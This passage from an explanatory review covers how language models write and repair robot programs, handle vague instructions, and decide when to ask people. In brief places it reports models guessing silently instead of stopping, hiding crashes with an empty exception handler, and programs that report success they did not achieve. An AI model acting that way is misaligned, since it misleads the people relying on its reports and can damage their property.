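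That 2.6% partly reflects sensible behaviour. If someone asks for a wooden block to be moved to the edge of the table and there are several blocks, any of them may do. Other responses are harder to defend, such as the 430 GPT-5.4 failures in which the plan involved a specific object or place that the picture gave no evidence for.

Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did no better than smaller ones, and models did worse with more reasoning. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer finds a workaround instead of stopping when it should.

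Telling the models in the prompt that holding back was acceptable had a much larger effect. On a smaller set of instructions, the rate of holding back rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Much of the silent guessing therefore seems to come from how people set the models up. But every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether the new prompt would also stop a robot from carrying out good requests.

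Coding agents that manage software and servers show a similar pattern. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, took 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files, and varied only the wording of the request. When the request named its target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several candidates, the share fell to 8.6%. Being unclear about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

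The agents hardly took the stakes into account. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared systems and be impossible to undo. If robot agents behave the same way, they will be hardly more careful with an unclear request when spilled coffee could ruin a laptop.

The comparison with robots is indirect, and two of the three models that Ji and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small. The agents also differed widely in how often they asked a question, with DeepSeek-v4 doing so in 1.7% of runs and Haiku in 44.5% when it ran in Claude Code. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models guess less.

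### Saying the same thing differently

Rewording a request without removing information causes much less trouble for large models that write code. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on nine simulated tasks, each worded six ways. The plain version of one task asked the robot to put the lemon and the peach in the trash. Other versions used synonyms, turned the command into a question, added chat and mistakes, or replaced the fruits' names with "the sourest and the biggest fruits".

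Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94.4% on the plain instructions when it wrote code, and between 88.9% and 94.4% on each kind of rewording. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 66.7% to 50.0% when it had to work out which objects the person meant. The differences for Claude are too small to mean much, since most categories had only nine instructions. The researchers made sure that every rewording still had one correct answer, so the test measured whether models understood the instructions, not how they handled missing information.

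Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, compared programs written by Claude Opus 4.6 with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), on the task of putting an apple in a pan with a real robot. The VLA succeeded with "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" but failed with "Move the apple onto the pan". The programs worked with both instructions and with a version full of typing errors, but failed with one long-winded description that the VLA handled.

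Two of Chen and colleagues' instructions didn't mention the pan. With "Put the apple away", Claude's program met every condition of the original task, so the apple ended up in the pan. With "Move the apple", it met only 60% of them. The researchers scored the pan as the correct destination both times, although a person who says "move the apple" may just want it out of the way. The first result looks like common sense only because Claude's guess matched what the researchers had in mind.

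Other VLAs are sensitive to wording too. In *RoboThink* (2026), one succeeded in 51% of trials with reworded instructions. Adding an agent that corrected the robot's movements raised this to 57%, and having the agent also turn indirect requests into plain commands raised it to 73%. In *CoBoVLA* (2026), the most damaging change was renaming an object, such as calling a bowl a "vessel" or a cabinet a "sideboard".

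Object names could also cause trouble, even if the model writing the program knows every synonym. The cup program passes the word "cup" to the recognition software, which might return a different list of objects for "mug", perhaps one without the pen holder. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem because their simulator supplied the objects without image recognition.

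Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) sought rewordings that kept the meaning of robot instructions, and rejected "drop the apple into the square" as a substitute for "place the apple into the square". The difference matters much more for a half-full cup of coffee, which would spill if dropped, than for an apple, which might only bruise.

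## Errors in programs the model writes

A clear, complete instruction can still lead to a faulty program. If the person at the desk says, "put the two empty cups in the sink, leave everything else alone, and don't carry anything over the laptop," the model might still call a function the robot doesn't have, pick up the wrong cup, or choose a grip that makes a later step impossible. Some of these mistakes stop the program with an error message. Others produce no message, and some of those go unnoticed until several steps later.

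### Invented functions and missing objects

The easiest mistake to notice is a call to a function that doesn't exist:

```python
for cup in find("empty cup"):
    pick(cup)
    place_gently(cup, get_pos("sink"))   # the robot has no such function
```

Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the robot would pick up the first cup before the program stopped with the message `name 'place_gently' is not defined`. Even an obvious error can interrupt a job partway through, in this case leaving the arm holding the cup.

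Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, list real messages from tests in which models adapted working programs to a different arm or gripper. Here are some of them:

| Error message | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| `'(' was never closed` | A bracket is missing |
| `name 'ball_position' is not defined` | The program uses a value it never computed |
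| `Environment has no attribute 'get_object_position'` | The model invented a function |
| `sawyer_pick() got unexpected keyword argument 'approach_distance'` | The function exists but has no such input |
| `Object 'drawer' not found in scene` | The program refers to an object that isn't there |
| `Object 'lemon' is not reachable` | The arm can't get to the object |
| `WAYPOINT_FAIL - Blocked by another object.` | Something is in the way |

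Most of the tested methods used small models, with about seven billion parameters, so a large current model would probably make the first few mistakes less often.

Replacing an invented function with a real one that has a similar name doesn't always work, because functions that do the same job can have very different names. To release an object, a program calls `open_gripper` on a robot with fingers but `deactivate_vacuum` on a robot with a suction cup. In one test, a system completed 58% of the tasks when it chose replacements by name, and 83% when it could consult a prepared record of what each function needs and does.

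A missing object produces an error only if some function complains about it. For `find`, an empty list is a valid result:

```python
for cup in find("empty mug"):    # nothing matches, so the list is empty
    pick(cup)
    place(cup, get_pos("sink"))
say("The cups are in the sink.")
```

If the recognition software labels the objects as cups and finds no mugs, the loop runs zero times. The robot doesn't move but still reports that the cups are in the sink.

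### Steps out of order or left out

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* describes a system in which a language model reviews robot programs that have failed. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) includes the reviewer's instructions, which give one example of a coding mistake as calling a place function before any grasp has finished. On the desk, that mistake could look like this:

```python
for cup in find("empty cup"):
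    place(cup, get_pos("sink"))
    pick(cup)
```

If `place` only moves the arm and opens the gripper, this program runs without an error. The arm goes to the sink with nothing in its gripper, comes back and picks up the first cup. On the second pass, the arm carries the first cup to the sink, releases it and comes back to pick up the second cup. The program ends with the arm holding that cup in the air. A `place` function that raised an error when the gripper was empty would have stopped the program at the start. The failures that Ying and colleagues call Disorder are of this type.

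A program can also leave out an essential step. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025), models wrote code for small devices that run an image-recognition network. One program compiled without errors but only read a colour sensor and never ran the network. A data-preparation script printed a success message and gave the location of a new file it had never saved, so the next stage failed when it tried to open the file. The study used microcontrollers rather than robots, and its models are now old, but a robot program can skip a step in the same way.

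### The wrong object and the wrong numbers

A program can do every step correctly with the wrong object:

```python
cups = find("cup")
for cup in cups[:2]:             # the first two in the list
    pick(cup)
    place(cup, get_pos("sink"))
```

The two empty cups came first when the robot looked at the desk earlier, so this program would have worked that day. But `find` doesn't guarantee any particular order. If someone moves the cups, the robot may take the coffee when it runs the same code, and every function call will still succeed. A single successful test wouldn't reveal the problem.

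Numbers can be wrong because of their units or because of where the robot measures them from. Suppose the person wants the coffee 30 centimetres to the right of the laptop:

```python
x, y, z = get_pos("laptop")
place(coffee, (x + 30, y, z))
```

The robot's positions are in metres, so this code sets a target 30 metres away, which most motion software would reject. Changing 30 to 0.3 fixes the units, but the direction may still be wrong. On many arms, *x* increases away from the robot's base, not to its right, so the cup would end up behind the laptop. The unit error is easier to catch because it puts the target out of the arm's reach.

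Two controllers for the same robot can even use different conventions. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs for a humanoid robot. Each program repeatedly sends ten numbers, covering walking, the positions of both hands and body height, to a separate controller that turns them into joint movements. The researchers used two controllers. The first measures hand positions from the torso, and the second measures them from the pelvis. One of the walking numbers sets how fast the robot turns in the first controller and which way it should face in the second. A program written for the wrong controller would still send ten valid numbers, so the researchers had to describe the conventions in the prompt.

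### Movements that fail or hit something

Many robots use a motion planner, software that searches for a path the arm can follow. If the planner finds no path, it reports an error, as with the lemon in the table above. But a planner can avoid only the obstacles it has been given, and simpler functions don't plan around obstacles at all. The desk robot's `place` moves in a straight line, so to keep a cup away from the laptop, the program would have to put the cup down at a free spot along the way and pick it up again. A program that calls `place` once will break the person's instruction without reporting an error.

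*HuGo* contains a clear case of a model detecting a collision but failing to interpret it correctly. In one simulated task, the humanoid has to walk up to a box on a podium, hold it between its hands and lift it. The programs often moved the hands straight to the width of the box without first opening them wide enough to clear it. With the more accurate controller, the hands only brushed the sides. The other controller was off by about 4 centimetres, enough to push the box off the podium.

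After a failed run, the model received measurements and video frames, wrote a diagnosis and edited its program. Its diagnosis was that the box had been pushed off, but it didn't identify the arms' approach as the cause, so its edits never fixed the approach. With the less accurate controller, success averaged 24.9%, even when the researchers generated ten programs and kept the best. A short hint about the geometry raised this to 72.3% with the same controller and commands. The model was therefore able to write a working approach, but it didn't infer from the failed runs that the approach needed to change.

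The same method worked much better when the mistake was close to its visible effect. One program pressed a button in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on the real robot, where the hand stopped a few centimetres short. The model identified the problem from the real runs, moved the target further in and made the hand press for longer. The success rate returned to 90%, though over only ten trials.

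### A grasp that spoils a later step

A grasp can succeed and still ruin the task. Suppose the desk robot also had a `grasp` function that takes a part of an object, and a `hang` function:

```python
grasp(cup, part="handle")
hang(cup, hook)      # the gripper is covering the handle
```

The first line works because the robot has a firm hold of the cup, but the second can't work because the gripper covers the part that has to go over the hook. If the program stops at `hang`, the error message will point to the wrong line. Moving the hook or retrying won't help.

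Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Bosch, NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, studied how well coding agents improve their programs by learning from test runs. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, they had agents write and revise programs for nine simulated tasks, testing 631 configurations in about 28,000 runs. They conclude that agents often have enough information but struggle to turn it into the right change to the program. One reason is that a failure can appear well after the decision that caused it, so an agent may change the wrong part.

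One task was to hang a wrench on a hook by the ring at its end. In some experiments, the agents' programs could read the wrench's exact position from the simulator, but this data didn't indicate where to grip it. The programs gripped the wrench near the far end, and the grip was too unstable to carry it. The problem became visible only during the carry, and the agents struggled to connect it to the grasp. None of the three sets of attempts with exact position data got above 10% success.

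### Where the programs in the study failed

Most of the study used five tasks: hanging the wrench, dropping two syringes into a disposal box, fitting a gear on a peg and starting it, plugging in a USB-C connector, and routing a cable around two pegs into a port. An agent wrote a program, which ran on four training layouts. The agent then received a written report of what happened and edited the program. The researchers measured success on ten layouts the agent never saw.

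Before each round of scoring, they ran the program once to see whether it crashed. Only 3% of these trial runs did, mostly because of wrong types of data, faulty function inputs or programs that wouldn't load. The agents repaired 88% of the crashes. Their instructions warned them not to fix a crash by telling Python to ignore it:

```python
try:
    pick(cup)
except Exception:
    pass             # carry on even if pick failed
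```

This removes the error message without fixing the error, so the program continues as if the robot were holding the cup.

An error message can also be misleading. In two tasks, the function for finding objects by description could recognise only certain colours. If a program used any other description, it got an error about missing files from a recognition model, a problem the agent couldn't have fixed by editing its code. The researchers added an explanation to the agents' instructions.

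They then sorted the remaining failures into ten categories. They counted each object separately, so a run that delivered one of two syringes counted as one success and one failure. The table shows percentages of failed objects. The first column covers the final programs from all the experiments on these five tasks, and the other two columns come from a comparison of models.

| Where the failure showed | All final programs | First programs | After two rounds of edits |
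|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the wrong place or not fully inserted | 49 | 31 | 39 |
| No workable grasp or path | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Run reached its time limit | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Object or part not found in the images | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Program stopped itself after a check | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Gripper missed or lost the object | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Hand stopped short or went off course | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Bug in the code or misuse of a function | 1 | 3 | 0 |
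| Simulator or computer failure | 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Object in place but not released, still or turning as required | under 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the final programs, the researchers categorized 47% of failed objects by an unmet goal condition, such as a syringe that wasn't in the box, 36% by an error message, and 18% by how the run ended, for example at the time limit. Misplaced objects were the largest category, and 93% of those failures came from programs that finished without an error.

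Ordinary coding bugs account for about 1 percentage point of the 36%. Nearly all the other messages came from the planner, the vision software or checks in the program itself. One program stopped because the hand was 109 millimetres from where it should have been, with a warning that closing the gripper would "grip whatever is beside the tool". Without that check, the program would have closed the gripper on the wrong thing and continued.

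The categories record where a failure became visible, which may not be where it began. A poor grasp or an error in the images, for instance, could cause a misplaced wrench. As the agents improved their programs, failures also moved to later steps in the task. At first, 70% of the failures in DeepSeek V4's wrench programs came from not finding the parts of the wrench. After two rounds of edits, that problem was gone, but the planner rejected every grasp or path, and the programs still never hung the wrench.

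A program can follow a clear instruction but fail to account for basic geometry, as happened in the syringe task. The robot had to drop syringes 150 millimetres long through a hole 55 millimetres wide, so each one had to go in end first. Agents without task-specific code from human experts wrote 19 first programs, and 17 of those programs carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. The human-written program treated the syringe as part of the moving arm, planned a path around obstacles and kept the syringe upright as it went in. None of the agents without expert code wrote anything equivalent. After feedback, many learned to turn the syringe above the lid and lower it vertically, but they relied on repeated attempts and on fixed heights and safety margins that would probably have to change for a longer syringe.

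### What the agents needed to know

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested how the written report affected an agent's ability to repair its program. Every agent in this test used Claude Opus 5, started from the same first program for each task, and worked without the experts' code. Those first programs succeeded 3% of the time. The agents then had up to five rounds of edits.

One type of report described only the start and end of each run, and another described every robot motion. The third described each skill, meaning a named stage of the program such as locating, grasping or carrying the wrench. The table gives success rates in percent.

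| Task | Per run | Per motion | Per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrench | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Syringes | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Gear | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| USB-C plug | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cable | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| Average | 25 | 36 | 52 |

The wrench task explains much of the difference. An agent that saw only the start and end of each run kept editing the final reaching movement, because that was where the wrench missed the hook. The mistake was an earlier wrong estimate of the ring's position. A report on each skill included that estimate, so the agent could find the error. Reports on each motion left it out, because estimating a position from an image doesn't move the robot.

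More detail about the steps wasn't always better. For the syringes, the short report worked best, probably because a syringe lying across the hole shows what went wrong. Reports on each skill had the highest average success, but much of their lead came from the wrench task. Without that task, success was about 29% with reports on each run, 34% with reports on each motion and 42% with reports on each skill.

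How the report described positions mattered too. In one run, the gripper closed 12 centimetres from the centre of the wrench. A report in room coordinates gave this as a distance along the room's axes. A report relative to the object gave it as 122 millimetres along the handle, and a more detailed version added that the nearest named part was the ring, 48 millimetres away. The agents could have calculated the other descriptions from the room coordinates, but they often failed to do so.

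Average success was 19% when the report gave only outcomes and error messages, 30% with room coordinates, 40% with positions relative to objects and 52% when the report also described the objects' parts. Reports with room coordinates and reports with relative positions had the same typical length, so length doesn't explain the rise from 30% to 40%. Most of that rise again came from the wrench task, where success went from 25% to 63%. Average success on the other four tasks rose only from about 31% to 34%.

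Sometimes the report lacked a fact the agent needed. In an early run of the USB-C task, the report listed the plug as seated, but the run scored zero because the gripper was still holding the plug. The instruction was only to insert the plug. After the researchers told the agent that it also had to release the plug, the next four training runs all succeeded.

### Writing a program and repairing one

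Models that write equally good first programs can differ greatly in how well they repair them. For this comparison, the agents had a general library of robot code and the experts' code for each task. The table shows the average success rate in percent on the five tasks and the typical size of an edit.

| Model | First program | After two rounds | Lines changed per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 77 | 54 |
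| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 45 | 74 | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 64 | 196 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 53 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 48 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 46 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 46 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38 | 44 | 30 |

Human-written programs averaged 82%. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra started with almost the same score, but Opus gained 29 percentage points and Astra gained 5. Nearly all of the difference in gains comes from two tasks. Opus improved from 22% to 60% on the wrench and from 0% to 100% on the USB-C plug, while Astra stayed at 0% on the wrench and improved from 15% to 30% on the plug. Astra's programs were slightly better than Opus's on the cable throughout.

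The researchers also ran Opus 5 at two lower effort settings, where it reached 81% and 74%. The lower settings barely changed how much the model reasoned, so the scores don't show that more effort improves repair. The researchers treat the three results as three samples of one model. Each score is the best a model reached within two rounds, so a bad second edit doesn't lower its score. All three Opus 5 results were far above Astra's, so the difference in repair is unlikely to be luck.

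Models that improved more tended to make larger edits. Opus 5 also wrote about 24% of the lines in its first programs as new code, compared with 4% to 7% for Astra, Sonnet, Kimi and DeepSeek, which relied more on the code they were given. But GPT-6 Sol raised its success rate on the USB-C plug from 0% to 100% with edits of only 6 to 29 lines. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, as DeepSeek reasoned at the greatest length and improved little.

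A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. A separate experiment tested agents on seven tasks, including four longer ones such as cooking and serving food in a simulated kitchen. The agents first wrote programs that used exact positions from the simulator, then converted them to use cameras. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Average success was 52%, compared with 46% for agents that used cameras from the start.

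One kitchen program picked up a pot by pinching a narrow tab on its handle. It succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs when given exact positions. When the positions came from a camera instead, success fell to between 0% and 30%, because the usable part of the tab was only a few millimetres wide, too narrow for a camera to locate reliably. The agent repeatedly identified the tab grasp as the problem, but it changed only how the arm reached for the tab and how often it retried, not where it held the pot, and success eventually fell to zero.

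## Asking the person what was meant

A coding agent can learn from a report on a failed run that the pot slipped, but no test of the code can reveal that the person wanted the cups in the dishwasher. Only the person can supply that information. The robot can ask before it moves, or the person can look over the program in advance or correct the robot afterwards. All of this takes the person's time, and answering several questions about a few cups can take as much effort as clearing them away by hand.

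A robot therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and the model's own assessment of whether it has understood is a poor basis for that rule. *CLARA* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that these models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands when they have no specific guidance.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, KnowNo, that lets the designer choose how often the robot may be wrong. The model receives the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few examples, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo compares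 letters because the probability of a sentence shrinks with every word, so comparing whole sentences would favour short ones.

These confidences can be badly off, so KnowNo checks them against past cases in which someone has marked the right answer. It does this by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidences into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. Each past case *i* gets a score:

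*s*ᵢ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right answer)

A high score means that the model put little confidence in the right answer. If there are *N* past cases and the designer accepts an error rate of ε, the cut-off *q* is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. In a new case, the software keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person.

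Suppose the desk robot has 19 past cases and an error target of 10%. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so *q* is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the software keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. For the cups, the model might list only three actions:

| Option | Confidence | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cups in the sink | 0.45 | Yes |
| Put the cups in the dishwasher | 0.35 | Yes |
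| Put the cups on the shelf | 0.15 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the cups should go in the sink or the dishwasher. If the model had given the sink 0.75 and the dishwasher 0.15, the robot would have used the sink without asking.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right answer passes the threshold set by the 18th score if the new score lands among the lowest 18, which has an 18 in 20 chance of happening. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a model with poor confidences gets a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

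### What the guarantee covers

The rank argument gives a guarantee that holds on average, over both new cases and possible sets of past cases:

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

A designer has only one set of past cases, and it may be unrepresentative. With 19 cases and a 10% error target, about one set in 100 would produce a robot that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 past cases and a stricter cut-off, set for about 89% success when the target is 85%.

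With that adjustment, the guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the choice of past cases, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks from the same source, provided that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. This is a rate over many tasks, so if a fifth of all requests are vague, a robot could meet a 90% target by getting every clear request right and half of the vague ones wrong.

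In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one case and score it as one minus the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right answer at any step. If those confidences were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score would be 0.6. The same cut-off then applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete task.

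### How often the robots asked

KnowNo met its targets but asked a lot of questions. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was to choose a correct plan for 85% of requests. The robot did so for 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help with 67% of requests. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until the model's confidences in them reached a set total, had to ask for help with 81% to do as well. With KnowNo, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

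In a longer task, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes. KnowNo chose correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. It asked a question at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers had deliberately made many requests ambiguous, so everyday requests might need fewer questions.

The share of requests that lead to a question doesn't show whether the questions were useful. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, point out that a good robot should ask whenever the request is ambiguous. They also describe a robot that is told to bring a soda and asks whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. KnowNo's scoring counts this as a success if the person wanted Coke, even though an apple isn't a soda.

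Their own method has the model reason about the request before it chooses. The researchers first give the model 400 past requests with the valid options marked, and for each one it writes an explanation of why those options were valid. For a new request, the software finds the three most similar past ones and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model can then either score the options for conformal prediction or state which ones fit. The table shows results, in percentages, for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen requests, some involving hazards such as a metal bowl in a microwave. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

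| Method | Right option kept | Asked | Asked about clear requests | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked for clarification on about half of the clear requests and was wrong in about a third of the cases where it acted without asking. The direct version did better on almost every measure but has no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee may matter less than it seems, because a score of 96.5% on 200 fresh requests is also statistical evidence, and it depends on the same assumption as the guarantee, that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Conformal prediction mainly adds a way for the designer to choose the error rate.

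Some questions are unnecessary because one of the options is impossible. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a score for whether the action is possible and safe. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the robot can see every object the option mentions and 0 otherwise. If no dishwasher is in view, the dishwasher option scores 0 and the desk robot uses the sink without asking. Another version prompts the model to judge whether the action is possible and safe, and uses the probability that it answers "True" as the score.

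When both methods succeeded on 60% of simulated table-top tasks, KnowNo asked the person a question on 30.1% of them and LAP on 8.9%. When both succeeded on 70% of kitchen requests with a real robot, KnowNo asked on 63% and LAP on 42%. That robot had no arm, so a person moved the objects, and a request counted as a success if the robot drove to the right place. Mullen and Manocha compared the methods across many thresholds and did not set one from past cases, so their results lack KnowNo's guarantee. A designer could calibrate LAP's scores from past cases, as KnowNo does.

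Yin and colleagues estimate their three sources of doubt about a plan separately, then combine them into one value:

*U* = 1 − (1 − 0.6*a*)*p* + 30*d*

Here *p* is the expected chance of success, *a* is 1 for an ambiguous instruction and 0 for a clear one, and *d* measures how unfamiliar the task is. If the task is familiar (*d* near zero) and *p* is 0.9, doubt is 0.10 for a clear instruction and 0.64 for an ambiguous one.

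They score methods on how well success improves as the robot asks for more help. Their method scored 0.534 on kitchen tasks and 0.732 on table-top tasks, compared with 0.395 and 0.351 for KnowNo's confidences. Much of the kitchen gain came from having a model judge whether each instruction was ambiguous, which raised the score to 0.501 when added to KnowNo's confidences. Introspective planning scored only 0.005, possibly because it already succeeded so often without help, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the robot performs badly. Their method needs training on the tasks it will face, and its doubt values don't correspond to actual failure rates.

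### Questions the robot never asks

If the person at the desk answers "the sink", the robot will still carry the coffee over the laptop and put the pens in the sink. It never asked whether a cup was full, because all of its options were about where the cups should go. If the model assigns enough probability to its list being incomplete, option E passes the threshold and the person can name another action. But the coffee won't raise that probability if the model hasn't taken it into account.

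KnowNo's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the right option is whichever one a person marked as right. If the people who marked the past cases also considered only destinations, choosing the sink counts as a success whatever happens on the way there.

KnowNo also checks a choice between short descriptions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, but a program contains many more choices. In the cup program, these are the destination, the search word, the order and the route. A designer could turn each into a multiple-choice question, but only after noticing that it was a choice. Of the five defects an instruction can have, KnowNo is therefore best suited to ambiguous words and missing details, and least suited to unstated constraints.

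The guarantee also no longer holds when new requests differ from past ones. Cases from an office kitchen are a poor guide to a workshop, or to the same kitchen after someone buys a pen holder that looks like a mug. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which trains the planning model to need less help, reports that its method worked on a real robot with tasks and surroundings unlike those in its calibration data. This is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

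Finally, the person may give a wrong answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, note that people may give incorrect or uncertain answers to hard questions, which leads to more questions. Their system asks about a visible feature that separates the candidate objects and is easy for people to name, and repeats this until one object is left.

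A robot can also use other clues before it asks. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a robot for requests such as "Bring me that cup". It turns towards the speaker's voice, works out where the person is pointing and asks one question if it still can't identify the object. Compared with a version that neither located voices nor asked questions, it did about 1.3 times as well when it could see the person and twice as well when it couldn't. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of asking the question from that of finding the speaker.

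### Corrections the robot keeps

People often notice what they left unsaid only when they see the robot do the wrong thing. ARCHITECT, the system that Chen, Jain and colleagues presented in July 2026, lets a person correct a robot in ordinary words and stores the correction for later tasks. A coding agent looks up the available functions and the state of the scene, writes a function for each part of the job, and then writes a short program that calls those functions. If the run goes wrong, the person says what to change, and the agent rewrites the program, using the execution trace to help find the code responsible.

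The agent also turns the correction into a "skill", a short note with advice and sample code. In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while the box was still high enough to fall. The central lines of the resulting skill, slightly simplified, are:

```python
move_ee_to_pose(place_pose)       # go to a point above the shelf
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
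set_gripper_width(0.085)          # let go
```

The second line lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres but stops when the force reaches 5 newtons, which means the box has touched something. The person didn't mention forces or distances. The note also includes guidance on when to use the method and a warning against ending the task with the box still in the gripper. The software adds every stored skill to the prompt for later programs.

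The researchers tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real robot arm. An expert could correct each program up to five times, and the final version then ran ten times. The table compares ARCHITECT's success rates, in percent, with those of Code as Policies, the vision-language-action model π0.5, and a version of ARCHITECT in which a model given images wrote the corrections.

| Task | Code as Policies | π0.5 | Corrections by a model | Corrections by a person |
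|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 20 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Block into basket | 40 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Baseball into bucket | 60 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 10 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 10 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Fold a cloth | 0 | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| Uncover a banana and move it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 18 | 36 | 38 | 81 |

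The last two columns give the fairest comparison because Code as Policies and π0.5 received no corrections. Human corrections made no difference on the two easiest tasks but a large difference on most of the others. Chen, Jain and colleagues explain that a person can immediately see when the gripper lets go too far above a surface, which is hard to judge from camera images. A person also knows that a baseball may slip if the gripper closes quickly.

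A separate study tested whether corrections carry over from one task to another. Six people first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, and then the task was to stand a pasta box on a shelf. Without the stored skills or any new corrections, the robot failed at the second task for all six people. With the skills, it succeeded for four. When people could also correct the second task, the average number of requests for a correction fell from 4.67 to 0.83. But if a grasp happened to work the first time, nobody corrected it, so the stored skills included no advice for the next time it failed. Of the three people who had given only one correction on the first task, two saw the robot fail at the second.

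These corrections mostly concerned how to grip, lift and lower objects in tasks whose goal was already clear. The study therefore provides little evidence about mistakes of intent, such as putting pens in a sink. In the six-person study, a model judged from camera images whether each step had worked, and participants gave a correction only when it reported a failure. In the desk example, such a model might have reported success because the cups were gone, and nobody would have been asked about the pens.

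### Showing the person the program first

Before the robot moves, a person could check the code, a description in plain words or a simulated preview, as well as a formal statement of what the program must do. The available studies suggest that people miss a lot in descriptions and previews, and even people who can program may miss errors in code. *Robo-Instruct* (2024) describes a program for a robot that collects toys from several rooms and can carry only one at a time. Once there is a toy in the living room, the program no longer drops the next one there, so the robot enters the third room with its gripper full and tries to pick up another. The program works with two rooms. The researchers chose this example because the error is hard to see, but they didn't measure how many readers would miss it.

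People who can't read code can check a plain-language description of what it does instead. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with ten marketing and sales professionals, using data analysis instead of robots. The participants read descriptions of what a model's code had done, which the researchers had checked were faithful to the code. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any flaws, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, the group caught none of the flaws consistently, and everyone missed some of the serious ones.

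Participants noticed explicit errors more often than omissions, so people might miss the problems with the cup program, which are omissions. A faithful description of the program would be "I will find every cup on the desk, carry each one to the sink and tell you when I have finished." Someone who wanted the cups in the dishwasher would probably object. But the description doesn't mention pens, coffee or the laptop, because the program doesn't either. To catch those problems, the person would have to look at the desk and imagine the robot following the description.

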